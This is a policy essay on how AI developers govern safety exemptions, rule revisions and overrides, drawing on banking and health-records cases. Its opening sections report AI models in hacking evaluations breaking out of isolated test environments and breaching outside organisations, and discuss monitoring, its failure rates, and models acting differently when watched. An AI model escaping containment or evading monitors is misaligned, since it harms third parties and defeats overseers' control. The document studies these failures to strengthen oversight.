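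The missing end date matters because the models kept improving. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, with Claude Sonnet 3.7. By 2026 it was testing Mythos 5, a far more capable model. If the company decided early on that such tests were safe without safeguards, that judgement may have been right at the time but no longer true for Mythos 5. Neither company has said whether anyone reconsidered the exemption as the models improved. An exemption could lapse whenever a new model scores well above the last one, which may be a better limit than a calendar date. OpenAI already records what would undermine its reasons for accepting a risk, and could build this limit on that record.

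Both companies relied on isolation as the compensating control. Anthropic wrote that running without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, acknowledges that the company had largely relied on this single layer of defence. OpenAI's environment did restrict internet access, but its models broke out. In a hacking test, the better the model does, the less the developer can trust the isolation. The developer therefore needs at least one other control that still works if the model is good at hacking.

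Monitoring could have been that control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current system, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Monitoring still seems to have been a workable control, since the company already monitored many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

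OpenAI also missed a chance to stop the tests. A team there had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious the activity was. They had part of the system repaired, and the tests resumed. Restarting a test after a security problem should need the same approval as the original exemption, from someone who has seen all the earlier warnings. OpenAI says it is now setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

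Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic found them only on 23 and 24 July, at least twelve weeks later, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed either. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a series of tests with lowered safeguards on 25 July. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. That was much faster, though three days is still slow when a model can act in seconds.

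### When a test needs an unrestricted model

Developers have good reason to switch some safeguards off during testing. A model may fail a hacking test because its filters blocked it, and the result is then a poor measure of the model's own abilities. A criminal who got past the filters or stole the weights could use those abilities in full, so the developer needs to know what they are before it can choose suitable safeguards.

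In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production version of ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This supports both sides of the argument. The exemption removed a great deal of protection, but a test with that protection in place would have shown little about the worst case.

The argument applies to filters and trained refusals, which change what the model does, but it is much weaker for monitoring. A monitor that only records and alerts doesn't restrict what the model can try, so it shouldn't lower the score much. One that ends a run when the model leaves the permitted area mostly removes results that the developer shouldn't want anyway. A false alarm can end a legitimate run, and a model may behave differently if it infers that someone is watching. But the developer can repeat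 the run and test how much the monitor changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to meet several conditions, which it says it also follows. Testers should verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, tell the model which systems it may and may not touch, and monitor the run continuously. If the model goes outside the permitted area, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

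These are sensible conditions, and real-time monitoring may be the most valuable. Anthropic found six problem runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, if a monitor stopped 90% of problem runs, there would still be a 45% chance that at least one got through in another 141,006 runs. If it stopped 99%, the chance would fall to about 6%. The calculation assumes that runs go wrong independently, which is generous, since four of Anthropic's six involved the same scenario and the same outside organisation. Still, it shows that a developer running this many tests needs a monitor that stops nearly all problem runs.

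Anthropic's published conditions do not include a named approver or an end date. An exemption in the EU's financial rules, which also concerns testing, is a good template for both. Banks must normally disguise real customer data before using it in test systems. They may use undisguised data only on specific testing occasions and for a limited period, with approval from the relevant department and a report to the staff who manage technology risk. For an AI developer, an equivalent exemption would cover one model version and one set of tests for perhaps two weeks. Someone outside the testing team would approve it, and the safety staff would receive a copy.

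Models may also run without safeguards outside formal tests. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September 2026 that AI companies had often not deployed safeguards on models used internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He called this "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but did not point to a particular case. Anthropic said in August that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than its new measures provide, which suggests that staff could still do so. Safeguards should be on by default. Only someone with a current exemption should be able to switch them off, and they should come back on as soon as the test ends.

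## Preventing a change of rule from serving as a bypass

Someone who can rewrite a safety rule doesn't need to override it. Suppose a developer may not release a model that scores above 20% on a test of hacking ability, and a new model scores 23%. An executive who releases it anyway has to override the check, and the log will record the decision. If the executive first raises the threshold to 25%, the model passes and the log records no override. Switching to an easier test or redefining "release" to exclude a preview for 10,000 customers would have the same effect.

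Developers need a process for correcting their rules, because some rules will turn out to be wrong, but that process shouldn't let them escape a rule that is sound. The US bank JPMorgan lacked such a process in 2012. A Senate subcommittee investigated and published its findings, along with many internal e-mails, in March 2013.

### How JPMorgan halved its measured risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, the traders roughly tripled the portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

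Several limits were supposed to restrain them. One used value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. JPMorgan calculated it at the 95% level, so a value at risk of $95 million meant that the bank expected to lose less than that on 19 trading days out of 20. The figure does not measure how large the loss could be on the twentieth day. When a measure went over its limit, managers could tell the traders to reduce their positions or approve a higher limit. Between January and the end of April, the office breached its limits and lower warning levels more than 330 times.

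In mid-January the portfolio pushed the office over its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved an increase in the bank's limit to $140 million until 31 January.

Meanwhile, the investment office was preparing a new way to calculate value at risk. The bank's model reviewers approved it on 30 January, a day before the temporary limit ran out. The new model cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. They could now take on about 44% more risk before reaching $95 million again, when the old model would have shown about $190 million.

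The temporary increase was an override with most of the features a good one needs. Two named executives approved it, for a stated amount and with an expiry date. The new model had no expiry date, and it halved the figure for every day that followed. This put the office comfortably under its limit, so nobody had to ask for another increase.

The model was also faulty. JPMorgan's own investigation found that staff had to copy data into spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated the market's volatility. An analyst in the investment office had developed the model, and the traders believed the old one overstated their risk.

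In April the bank reported that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. On 10 May it replaced the new model with the old one and corrected the average to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

The new model was only part of the problem, since the traders also breached other limits and kept trading. In late February a separate measure estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the numbers as "garbage". The bank had told its regulator about the value-at-risk breach and the new model, and the regulator did not object at the time. Disclosure achieves little unless the people who receive it ask why the measured risk has suddenly fallen.

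### Three changes to AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, which are published policies covering the risks they test for and what they require before training or releasing a model. Developers can also change these frameworks, although laws in California and the EU now require large developers to publish one and follow it. Three revisions since April 2025 loosened a requirement or made it conditional.

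| Revision | Before | After | Timing | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | No exception for a rival's release | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | One day before the release of o3 and o4-mini | A rival's release could raise the overall risk and limit what OpenAI's safeguards achieve |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | Security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | Eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks that the standard addresses |
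| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Firm plans for Anthropic, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it won't follow alone | Two weeks after a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | A developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe |

OpenAI's exception applies once it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released such a model. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards against the same danger only if it meets three conditions. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's while sharing information to support that claim.

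The idea behind the exception is reasonable. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from another company's model, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm but still block students with innocent questions. But a second unsafe model can reach people who don't use the first. The rival may also withdraw or fix its model later, and the exception doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if that happens. It also doesn't require OpenAI to announce in advance that it will relax them.

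The three conditions also cover less than they seem to. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether any model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any public acknowledgement.

There is no sign that OpenAI added the clause so that it could release o3. OpenAI found that neither o3 nor o4-mini had reached the "High" level of capability at which the framework requires special safeguards, so it did not need the exception. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, so the new models needed no persuasion rating. This probably did not affect their release either, because earlier models had scored no higher than "medium", which the old rules allowed.

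The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 change is harder to dismiss. Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

Anthropic says the standard addresses the danger of many people getting an unguarded model that can help them make weapons. It thinks a universal jailbreak, one that works for many requests, is more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. The other danger was that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't require stealing the weights.

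This argument is plausible, though one theft could still supply many users if the thief published the weights. Anthropic could also have made the same argument on 31 March, when it issued the previous version without changing the footnote. It is unclear from the change log whether the company's security would have met the old wording on launch day. If it would not have, the new footnote had the same effect as an override; otherwise, the change made no difference to the release.

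### Anthropic's move from a promise to a plan

The February 2026 revision was much larger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. This promise didn't depend on what other developers did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned improvements, which are public goals and "not hard commitments".

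Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Changing a rule before a release depends on it is better than changing it in the final week. But a difficult decision was already approaching. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

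The new policy still contains some commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the rivals with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary.

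OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's therefore have different defaults. OpenAI's normal safeguards apply until it can confirm that a rival has done worse. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only once it has good evidence about its rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to judge them. In a close race between secretive companies, the stricter rule would stay in force more often under OpenAI's text. Anthropic has the better approval process, because its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any risk report that relies heavily on the dangers other companies' models already pose, while OpenAI's clause doesn't require board approval.

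The revision also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks, and record noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time. It must obtain an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. These duties help outsiders judge Anthropic's decisions, but they don't replace a promise to stop.

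### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. Some changes were plainly stricter, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Others were mixed. The July version requires the company to disclose every redaction in a public risk report, but it requires the full text to go to at least 200 employees rather than all staff with regular clearance.

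Two of the four revisions changed the threshold for automated research, and crossing that threshold can make the outside review compulsory. In February the policy described it as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice as much progress or only twice as productive researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant twice as much progress.

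In July, Anthropic settled a harder case, deciding that AI could double the rate of progress without crossing the threshold if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose that better methods and more computing power normally make AI training nine times as effective each year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Now suppose that progress would have slowed to three times a year without AI doing research, but that AI's work keeps it at nine. AI has doubled the rate, since 3 × 3 = 9, but overall progress is no faster than before.

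Anthropic explained that it wants to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and speeds up, and that a steady rate may stay steady. This reason is coherent, but the July wording could also delay when stricter duties apply, even while AI does most of the work. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and having to keep reinterpreting it gives the company room to choose a convenient reading.

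To meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework instead of revising its Preparedness Framework. The new framework covers harms that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. It also includes harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025. A developer can't drop a category set by law the way it can drop one from its own policy. However, OpenAI still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

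Failing to revise a rule can also cause problems. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. Its Astra model apparently reached that level before the update. When a company has to write a standard while a finished model is waiting, even honest staff will find it hard to ignore which requirements the model can already meet.

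### The case for revising early rules

Developers reply that they wrote their first frameworks with very little experience and have to correct them. Anthropic's review of its first year under its framework partly supports this. The company had promised to test its models every three months, but found that this pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It had also promised to show a sixfold safety margin between its current models and a dangerous threshold, but found that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

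The review also lists four ways Anthropic fell short of its own rules. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tasks, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the sixfold margin. The remedy for the missing techniques was only better tracking, but the remedies for the other three included changing the text of the policy.

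The delay was only three days, and Anthropic itself published the list of four cases, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. Accusing the company of rewriting whatever rules it fails to meet therefore seems too harsh. Still, it extended the deadline by three months, far more than a three-day delay required. A reviewer could check a year later whether the extension led to the better testing it was meant to allow.

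Developers have also replaced exact rules with judgement. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. OpenAI still sets test scores in advance, but they only feed into a "holistic judgment". Both approaches can catch dangers that a fixed test would miss, but they also let a developer bypass a check without changing the rule, because the same people can reach a different conclusion under the same words. That is harder to detect than the change at JPMorgan, where investigators could compare the old risk model's $132 million with the new model's $66 million.

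### Telling a revision from an evasion

Who proposed a change is a useful clue to whether it is a bypass. At JPMorgan, the office restrained by the limit proposed the change. At AI developers, the people who decide on releases usually help change the rules too. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, so it also helps to know who first noticed the problem. A complaint from the staff who run a test, made months before the next launch, is more convincing than one from the product team whose model has just failed it.

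The strongest evidence that a rule change is serving as a bypass is that a pending decision depends on it. An auditor can check this by applying the old rule to the model awaiting release. If the model passes only under the new rule, the developer should treat the release as an override, however good the new rule is.

A revision's closeness to a launch does not by itself show that the revision was a bypass. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 611 days between September 2023 and the launch of Claude Opus 4. A launch on a random day in that period would have had only about a 4% chance of falling within eight days after a revision, so the timing was probably not a coincidence. But staff often discover that a rule is badly written when they first have to apply it, which happens just before a launch. Closeness is also very weak evidence when revisions are frequent. From February to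 July 2026, Anthropic issued a new version about every 34 days, so almost a quarter of all days in that period fell within eight days after one.

Reviewers can also ask whether the revision tightens anything. Developers who have learned from experience should find that some of their rules were too lax and others too strict. If every correction makes release easier, they are probably looking for only one kind of mistake. But a developer can pair a small tightening with a large loosening, so a reviewer should compare what each change does. Anthropic's July revision, for instance, adds a duty to disclose redactions but narrows the circulation of full reports. The first change doesn't offset the second, because an employee who knows that a passage is missing still can't read it.

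### Procedures that make convenient changes harder

A waiting period is probably the most useful safeguard. A stricter rule can apply at once, but a looser one should apply only after, say, 60 days. The wait should be longer than the usual time between a model's final tests and its release, so nobody can see a bad result and change the rule in time to help that model. Anthropic publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a change can take effect without notice. With a 60-day wait, its May 2025 change would have applied from 13 July. To launch Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, the company would have had to meet the old wording or record an override with its reasons.

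A bad rule could hold up a safe and useful model for two months. For example, a test might fail every model that mentions a virus, including those that only explain vaccines. The developer can then override the check for that one release while the permanent change waits. An override is more awkward than changing the rule on the spot, but it records who approved it and why, so a reviewer can examine the decision.

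The developer should also not apply a looser rule to any model already being tested, even after the waiting period ends. Otherwise, a team could hold back a model that failed until the new rule takes effect. Testing should count as starting with the model's first safety evaluation, and renaming the model or training it a little further should not reset the start date.

Running the old and new measures side by side would expose many faulty replacements. Until the comparison is complete, the stricter result should apply. JPMorgan should have investigated why its old model gave a value at risk of $132 million and its new one $66 million. The bank could also have compared both estimates with actual losses. Losses should exceed a correct 95% value-at-risk estimate on about three of 60 trading days. If daily results follow a bell curve and the old model is right, losses would exceed the new model's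 estimate on about 12.

An AI developer can run the old and new versions of its tests on older models that it knows well, since it can rarely compare the tests with real disasters. If the old test flagged six of ten models and the new one flags two, the team proposing the change should explain why the new test doesn't flag the other four. Running two sets of tests takes staff time and computing power, so the developer might run both for the next two or three releases and then retire the old set.

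Someone who isn't responsible for the release should approve any loosening of the rule. Anthropic partly does this, because its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's leadership has the final say on changes to its Preparedness Framework, as it does on releases. Separate approval isn't enough, however. JPMorgan's model reviewers didn't work for the traders, yet they approved a model that depended on hand-filled spreadsheets. Approvers also need the side-by-side results and enough time to reject the proposal.

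Finally, a public change log lets outsiders compare the old and new wording. Anthropic's is quite good. The company gives reasons for its changes and publishes marked-up copies of most of the recent small revisions. For the February 2026 rewrite, where readers would need a marked-up copy most, the log links to an explanation but lists no such copy. The label given to a change can also mislead, as when OpenAI's log lists the rival-release clause as part of an effort to "clarify" its focus on the risk that its own models add. In each entry, developers should state whether the change makes any release easier, who proposed it and which models were under test at the time.

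A public log won't show changes to unpublished settings, such as the exact score at which a test counts as failed. The developer can record these settings in a file before testing starts and publish the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Outsiders couldn't read the settings from the code, but an auditor with the original file could later confirm that nobody had changed the threshold after seeing the test score.

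## Recording and reviewing every override

A record of an override lets someone who wasn't there decide afterwards whether it was justified. To judge it fairly, the reviewer needs to see what people knew at the time as well as what they did. Skipping a test may be sensible if the test has a 1% chance of finding a serious fault and reckless if it has a 30% chance, whether or not the release goes smoothly.

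### What a record should contain

In the earlier example, engineers release a fix early because criminals are breaking into customer accounts. The record of that override should contain the entries below, and the software that grants overrides should fill in nearly all of them.

| Entry | Who writes it | What the reviewer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, who approved and who acted | System, from their logins | Checks that the approver was independent |
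| When the override started and ended | System | Checks that it ended on time |
| Which check it skipped, for which exact version | System | Looks for unrelated changes in the release |
| Test results, alarms and risk estimates at that moment | System, as a saved copy | Judges the decision on what people knew |
| Why waiting would have been worse | Requester | Looks for independent evidence of the emergency |
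| Commands run and settings changed | System | Looks for anything the approver didn't allow |
| Result of the skipped test, once someone runs it | System | Compares it with the estimate of the risk |

IMY's *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from Sweden's privacy regulator, asks hospitals and clinics to log similar facts, including what someone did with a patient's data, where and when. OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access*, a 2024 assessment by Australia's privacy regulator, suggests also recording two things that only a person can supply when staff open a restricted record in an emergency: the threat they were responding to and why they couldn't get the patient's consent.

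People are much less reliable at recording the rest. OAIC compared the records that clinics and pharmacies kept of their emergency access with an automatic central log. All but one of those that said they recorded every use had apparently missed some. Most made their entries by hand, and someone handling an emergency has more urgent things to do. Someone misusing an override also has a reason not to record it.

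An automatic log can fail to show who acted. If clinic staff share a login, the log shows only that someone at the clinic opened a patient's record. AI developers have a newer version of this problem, because an engineer's AI agent may override a safety check under its own account. The log entry should name both the agent and the person who gave it the task.

Neither the requester nor the approver should be able to edit the record afterwards. If an entry is wrong, they can add a correction below it, so that the reviewer sees both.

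### Emergency access to My Health Record

My Health Record is Australia's national system of online health summaries, which include a patient's medicines, allergies and test results. By default, any registered organisation treating a patient can open that patient's record. Patients can restrict access with a code, but staff can override the restriction in an emergency. Emergency access lasts up to five days, according to *My Health Record emergency access function*, a fact sheet from the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system.

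The law allows this if staff reasonably believe it is necessary to reduce a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. It also allows this to reduce a serious threat to public health or safety. Each use automatically notifies the agency, so the log doesn't depend on anyone remembering to report it.

In 2019 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined what the agency did with this information. Emergency access had risen from 80 uses in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1% of all access to the system. Part of the rise probably came from the system's expansion, because the government had begun creating a record for everyone who didn't opt out.

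Only 8.2% of the uses involved a record whose owner had set access controls. In the other cases there were no controls to override, and staff treating the patient could have opened the record normally. ANAO concluded that the staff needed more training.

The 8.2% figure shows a lot of needless use, but it neither proves nor rules out snooping. Using emergency access on an unlocked record reveals nothing that ordinary access would have hidden, and a curious employee could open an unlocked record without the emergency function and never appear in these figures. Patients had set a code on only about 0.1% of records, so staff used the function on locked records dozens of times more often than they would have by chance. Presumably at least some of them used it because a lock had stopped them. A reviewer with little time should start with the locked records, where the override exposed something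 the patient had chosen to hide.

The agency asked for a written explanation of every use and kept detailed records of the answers. Some organisations never replied, and some replies indicated a possible breach of the law. The agency had a written procedure for monitoring emergency access, but it didn't cover how to assess the replies or what to do next. At the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the organisations had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator. ANAO doesn't say how many cases there were.

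The agency agreed to review its procedures. According to The Cyber Post, it later produced a compliance plan for emergency access and promised to keep monitoring the function.

### What clinics and pharmacies knew about their own overrides

By 2022, staff were using emergency access far more often: 6,557 times in the year, or about 546 times a month. OAIC sent a survey to 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used it that year, according to the agency's log. It received 272 replies, some incomplete.

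Of the 222 organisations that answered a question about their use in 2022, 145 (65%) reported none. Only 37 gave the right number. Some may have been reluctant to admit it, but OAIC's explanation is that most managers didn't know what their staff were doing.

The survey's other answers support that explanation. Only 28% of respondents said that staff recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. More than half of those that reviewed their records had no schedule for it. Eighty-nine respondents had a written policy on which records to keep, but almost half of these admitted that they didn't keep those records.

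Many organisations also used the function for the wrong purpose, including 65 that said they used it when the patient had consented. OAIC warned others against using it to look at their own records, to check job applicants' vaccinations or when patients had forgotten their codes. Fourteen respondents, or 5%, gave only reasons that the law doesn't allow. OAIC considered inappropriate use "limited" on this evidence, but acknowledged that organisations may have underreported it. That seems likely, since so many didn't know the function had been used at all.

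Sixteen organisations said they had found actual or possible misuse. Six said they had reported it to the agency and five to OAIC, as the law requires, but OAIC could confirm only three of those five reports. The survey did not cover public hospitals, which OAIC had no power to assess in this way and which probably see more real emergencies. Practices and pharmacies accounted for 2,443 of the year's 6,557 uses.

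The volume of work doesn't explain the lack of review. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 6,557 of the country's overrides would take about 2,200 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job. Getting replies from the organisations would add time, but it would still be a small task for a national agency.

### My Health Record since the survey

There seems to be no newer public count of emergency access, but the regulator publishes figures on data breaches of every kind in the system. It received 39 notifications in the year to June 2024 and 18 the year after, according to OAIC's *Annual report of the Australian Information Commissioner’s activities* (2024 and 2025). None came from the agency in either year. Organisations may have had fewer breaches or noticed fewer of them, and the survey gives some reason to suspect the second.

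Penalties have been rare. As of mid-2025, OAIC had never started court proceedings over My Health Record or asked an organisation for a legally enforceable promise to improve. In 2023–24 it made formal findings against four healthcare organisations, all for inadequate written access policies. But the survey showed that an organisation can have a good written policy and still not follow it.

The Australian Department of Health's *Review of the My Health Records Legislative Instruments* (March 2026) reported that some staff were still using emergency access for patients who had forgotten their codes. Some organisations it consulted wanted to shorten the access to 24 hours, and some wanted a separate route for patients who consent. The department replied that a separate route would require a change to the Act, which was outside the review. It promised better education and said it might improve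 the software. A separate route would also make emergency access easier to review, because harmless cases would no longer fill the log.

The Australian Government's *My Health Records Rules 2026* (2026), which took effect on 1 April 2026, require healthcare organisations to keep records, including access logs, and to provide a copy within seven days if the agency asks for one. User account records must be kept for five years. Healthy North Coast's *My Health Records Rules* (2026), a guide from a regional health network, notes that the rules don't state a period for access logs and advises keeping them for five years as well. An AI developer should keep an override record for as long as anyone uses the version it concerns, and for several years afterwards, because a fault may take a long time to appear.

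The system must also let patients receive an electronic notice when someone uses emergency access to open their record. Patients can be very good reviewers, since someone who was at home in good health that day will know immediately that something is wrong. But relatively few patients have any restrictions for staff to override. According to the Australian Digital Health Agency (2026), more than 72,000 people had set advanced access controls by July 2026, in a system with over 23 million records.

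### An e-mail the same night

The trial of e-mail warnings mentioned earlier suggests that a quick response to misuse can be very effective. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied a large American teaching hospital from January to July 2018. Its monitoring software flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating.

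That night the hospital e-mailed 219 of them to say that they had opened a patient's record with no known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no e-mail. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, to avoid affecting the results.

Four of the employees who received the warning (2%) opened a patient's record without authorisation again during the trial, compared with 90 of those who received no warning (40%). The unwarned group made 326 further unauthorised visits, 313 of them to the same patient's record as the first. This suggests that most of these employees were following a particular person, perhaps a relative or colleague, rather than browsing at random.

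In the unwarned group, 27% of repeat offences happened within ten days of the first offence and 83% within 90 days. A reviewer who read the log once a quarter would therefore have been too late to prevent many of them. The trial probably undercounts late repeats, because employees the software flagged in July had only days or weeks left to reoffend.

The study has several weaknesses. The researchers write that the hospital "randomly selected" the employees to warn, yet they label the trial non-randomised and don't explain why. They also don't compare the two groups' jobs or past behaviour, so the groups may have differed from the start. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for detecting this kind of misuse. The methods section also contains an unrelated sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that looks like a leftover from another paper.

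The gap between 2% and 40% is too large for modest differences between the groups to explain, so the warning probably worked. It is less certain that a warning would work as well on overrides at an AI developer. The hospital employees were satisfying their curiosity, and learning that someone had noticed may have been enough to stop them. An engineer who skips a test to meet a deadline will face more deadlines, and perhaps a manager who wants the test skipped again.

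The hospital later verified that every flagged visit was a real violation. A reviewer who has just been notified of an override can't yet be sure it was a violation, so the first message should ask for an explanation without accusing anyone.

### The alerts about Jérôme Kerviel

Reviewers need to check explanations as well as ask for them. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion because of unauthorised trades by Jérôme Kerviel, who had hidden them behind fictitious ones. The bank's inspectors published their findings in May. Kerviel's trades had set off internal alerts 93 times, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a trade-press account of the inquiry.

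The inspectors concluded that control staff had been too ready to believe Kerviel's explanations. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the inspectors' summary report, lists seven occasions when he backed an explanation with forged e-mails. The bank also didn't monitor cancelled or modified trades. When asked about a fictitious trade, Kerviel could therefore call it a mistake and cancel it, and the problem no longer appeared on screen.

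Most of the staff who accepted these answers were following the rules. Baseline, a technology magazine, reported the inspectors' finding that controls had mostly been carried out according to the bank's procedures but had not exposed the fraud. In the French version of the report, Société Générale adds that staff rarely broke procedure but did not systematically check beyond what it required. A plausible e-mail is enough to close a case if the procedure requires an answer but not proof.

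They were also short of time. A separate review by the accounting firm PwC found that the bank had not given its support and control staff enough resources for the level of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. Checking an explanation takes longer than accepting it, so staff with too many alerts will tend to accept explanations without checking them.

Staff handled all 93 alerts under the same procedures, which had the same gap each time, so the alerts were evidently not independent chances to catch Kerviel. If they had been, and each had just a 5% chance of leading someone to check his story with an independent source and so expose him, his chance of getting through all 93 would have been less than 1%. Adding more alerts would have done little to fix the gap.

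At least one fact in every explanation for an override should come from someone other than the requester. If an engineer writes that customers were losing access to their accounts, the reviewer can check the complaints the support team received that night. The reviewer should also see the requester's earlier overrides on the same screen, to spot patterns. At a bank, for example, one cancelled trade looks like a slip, but dozens of queries about the same trader are a reason to examine everything he did.

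### Which overrides to review, and how soon

An AI developer should review every override of a check that protects people from serious harm. If there are ten overrides a week and each review takes an hour, reviewing them all takes about a quarter of one person's time. If there are hundreds a week, either the check too often blocks work without reason or staff routinely use the emergency route. Reviewing only a sample would hide that problem, so the developer should fix the check first.

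Reviewing only a sample of overrides is reasonable for minor checks, such as repeating a passed test after a cosmetic change. IMY recommends combining systematic selection with some randomness. Systematic selection could cover overrides made at odd hours, by people who seldom use them, or in the week before a launch. Random selection matters because staff may learn what triggers a review and avoid it. The sample size depends on how rare misuse is, and IMY sets no general number.

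The reviewer should also look for overrides that have no record. The release system records which versions are live and which tests each has passed. Any live version that hasn't passed every test should have an override record. If it doesn't, either the log is faulty or someone has circumvented the check. OAIC's most striking result came from a similar comparison, between the clinics' answers and the agency's log.

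Because repeats can follow quickly, the reviewer should be notified of an override within minutes and take a first look within a day, including at weekends if the change affects the public. This first look only needs to establish whether the emergency was real and whether the substitute safeguards are working. The full review should finish before the override expires, which is about three days in the account fix example. After that, the skipped test has been run or the fallback has taken effect, and the reviewer can change much less. If the skipped check was minor, a review within two weeks is soon enough.

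These deadlines are based on judgement, since no study has compared different ones at an AI developer. If a reviewer misses a deadline, the review should go automatically to the reviewer's superior, and then to the board's safety committee if it is still unfinished a week later. The developer should not block further overrides until the reviewer catches up, because that would put pressure on the wrong people and might leave users exposed in the next emergency.

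The Australian agency had no written procedure for requesters who didn't reply. After two working days without an answer, the developer could treat the override as unjustified and suspend that person's right to request another. Their colleagues could still use the emergency route.

### Who reviews, and what they can reverse

The reviewer should have taken no part in the override and should not work for the manager responsible for the release. They must also understand the change well enough to recognise a bad explanation, which many reviewers of firefighter accounts struggled to do. One solution is to pair an engineer from another team with someone from internal audit. The engineer can tell, for example, whether the fix needed to touch the login system, and the auditor is more likely to ask for proof that the emergency happened.

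The review team also has to grow with the number of releases, or it will soon have more work than it can handle, as Société Générale's control staff did.

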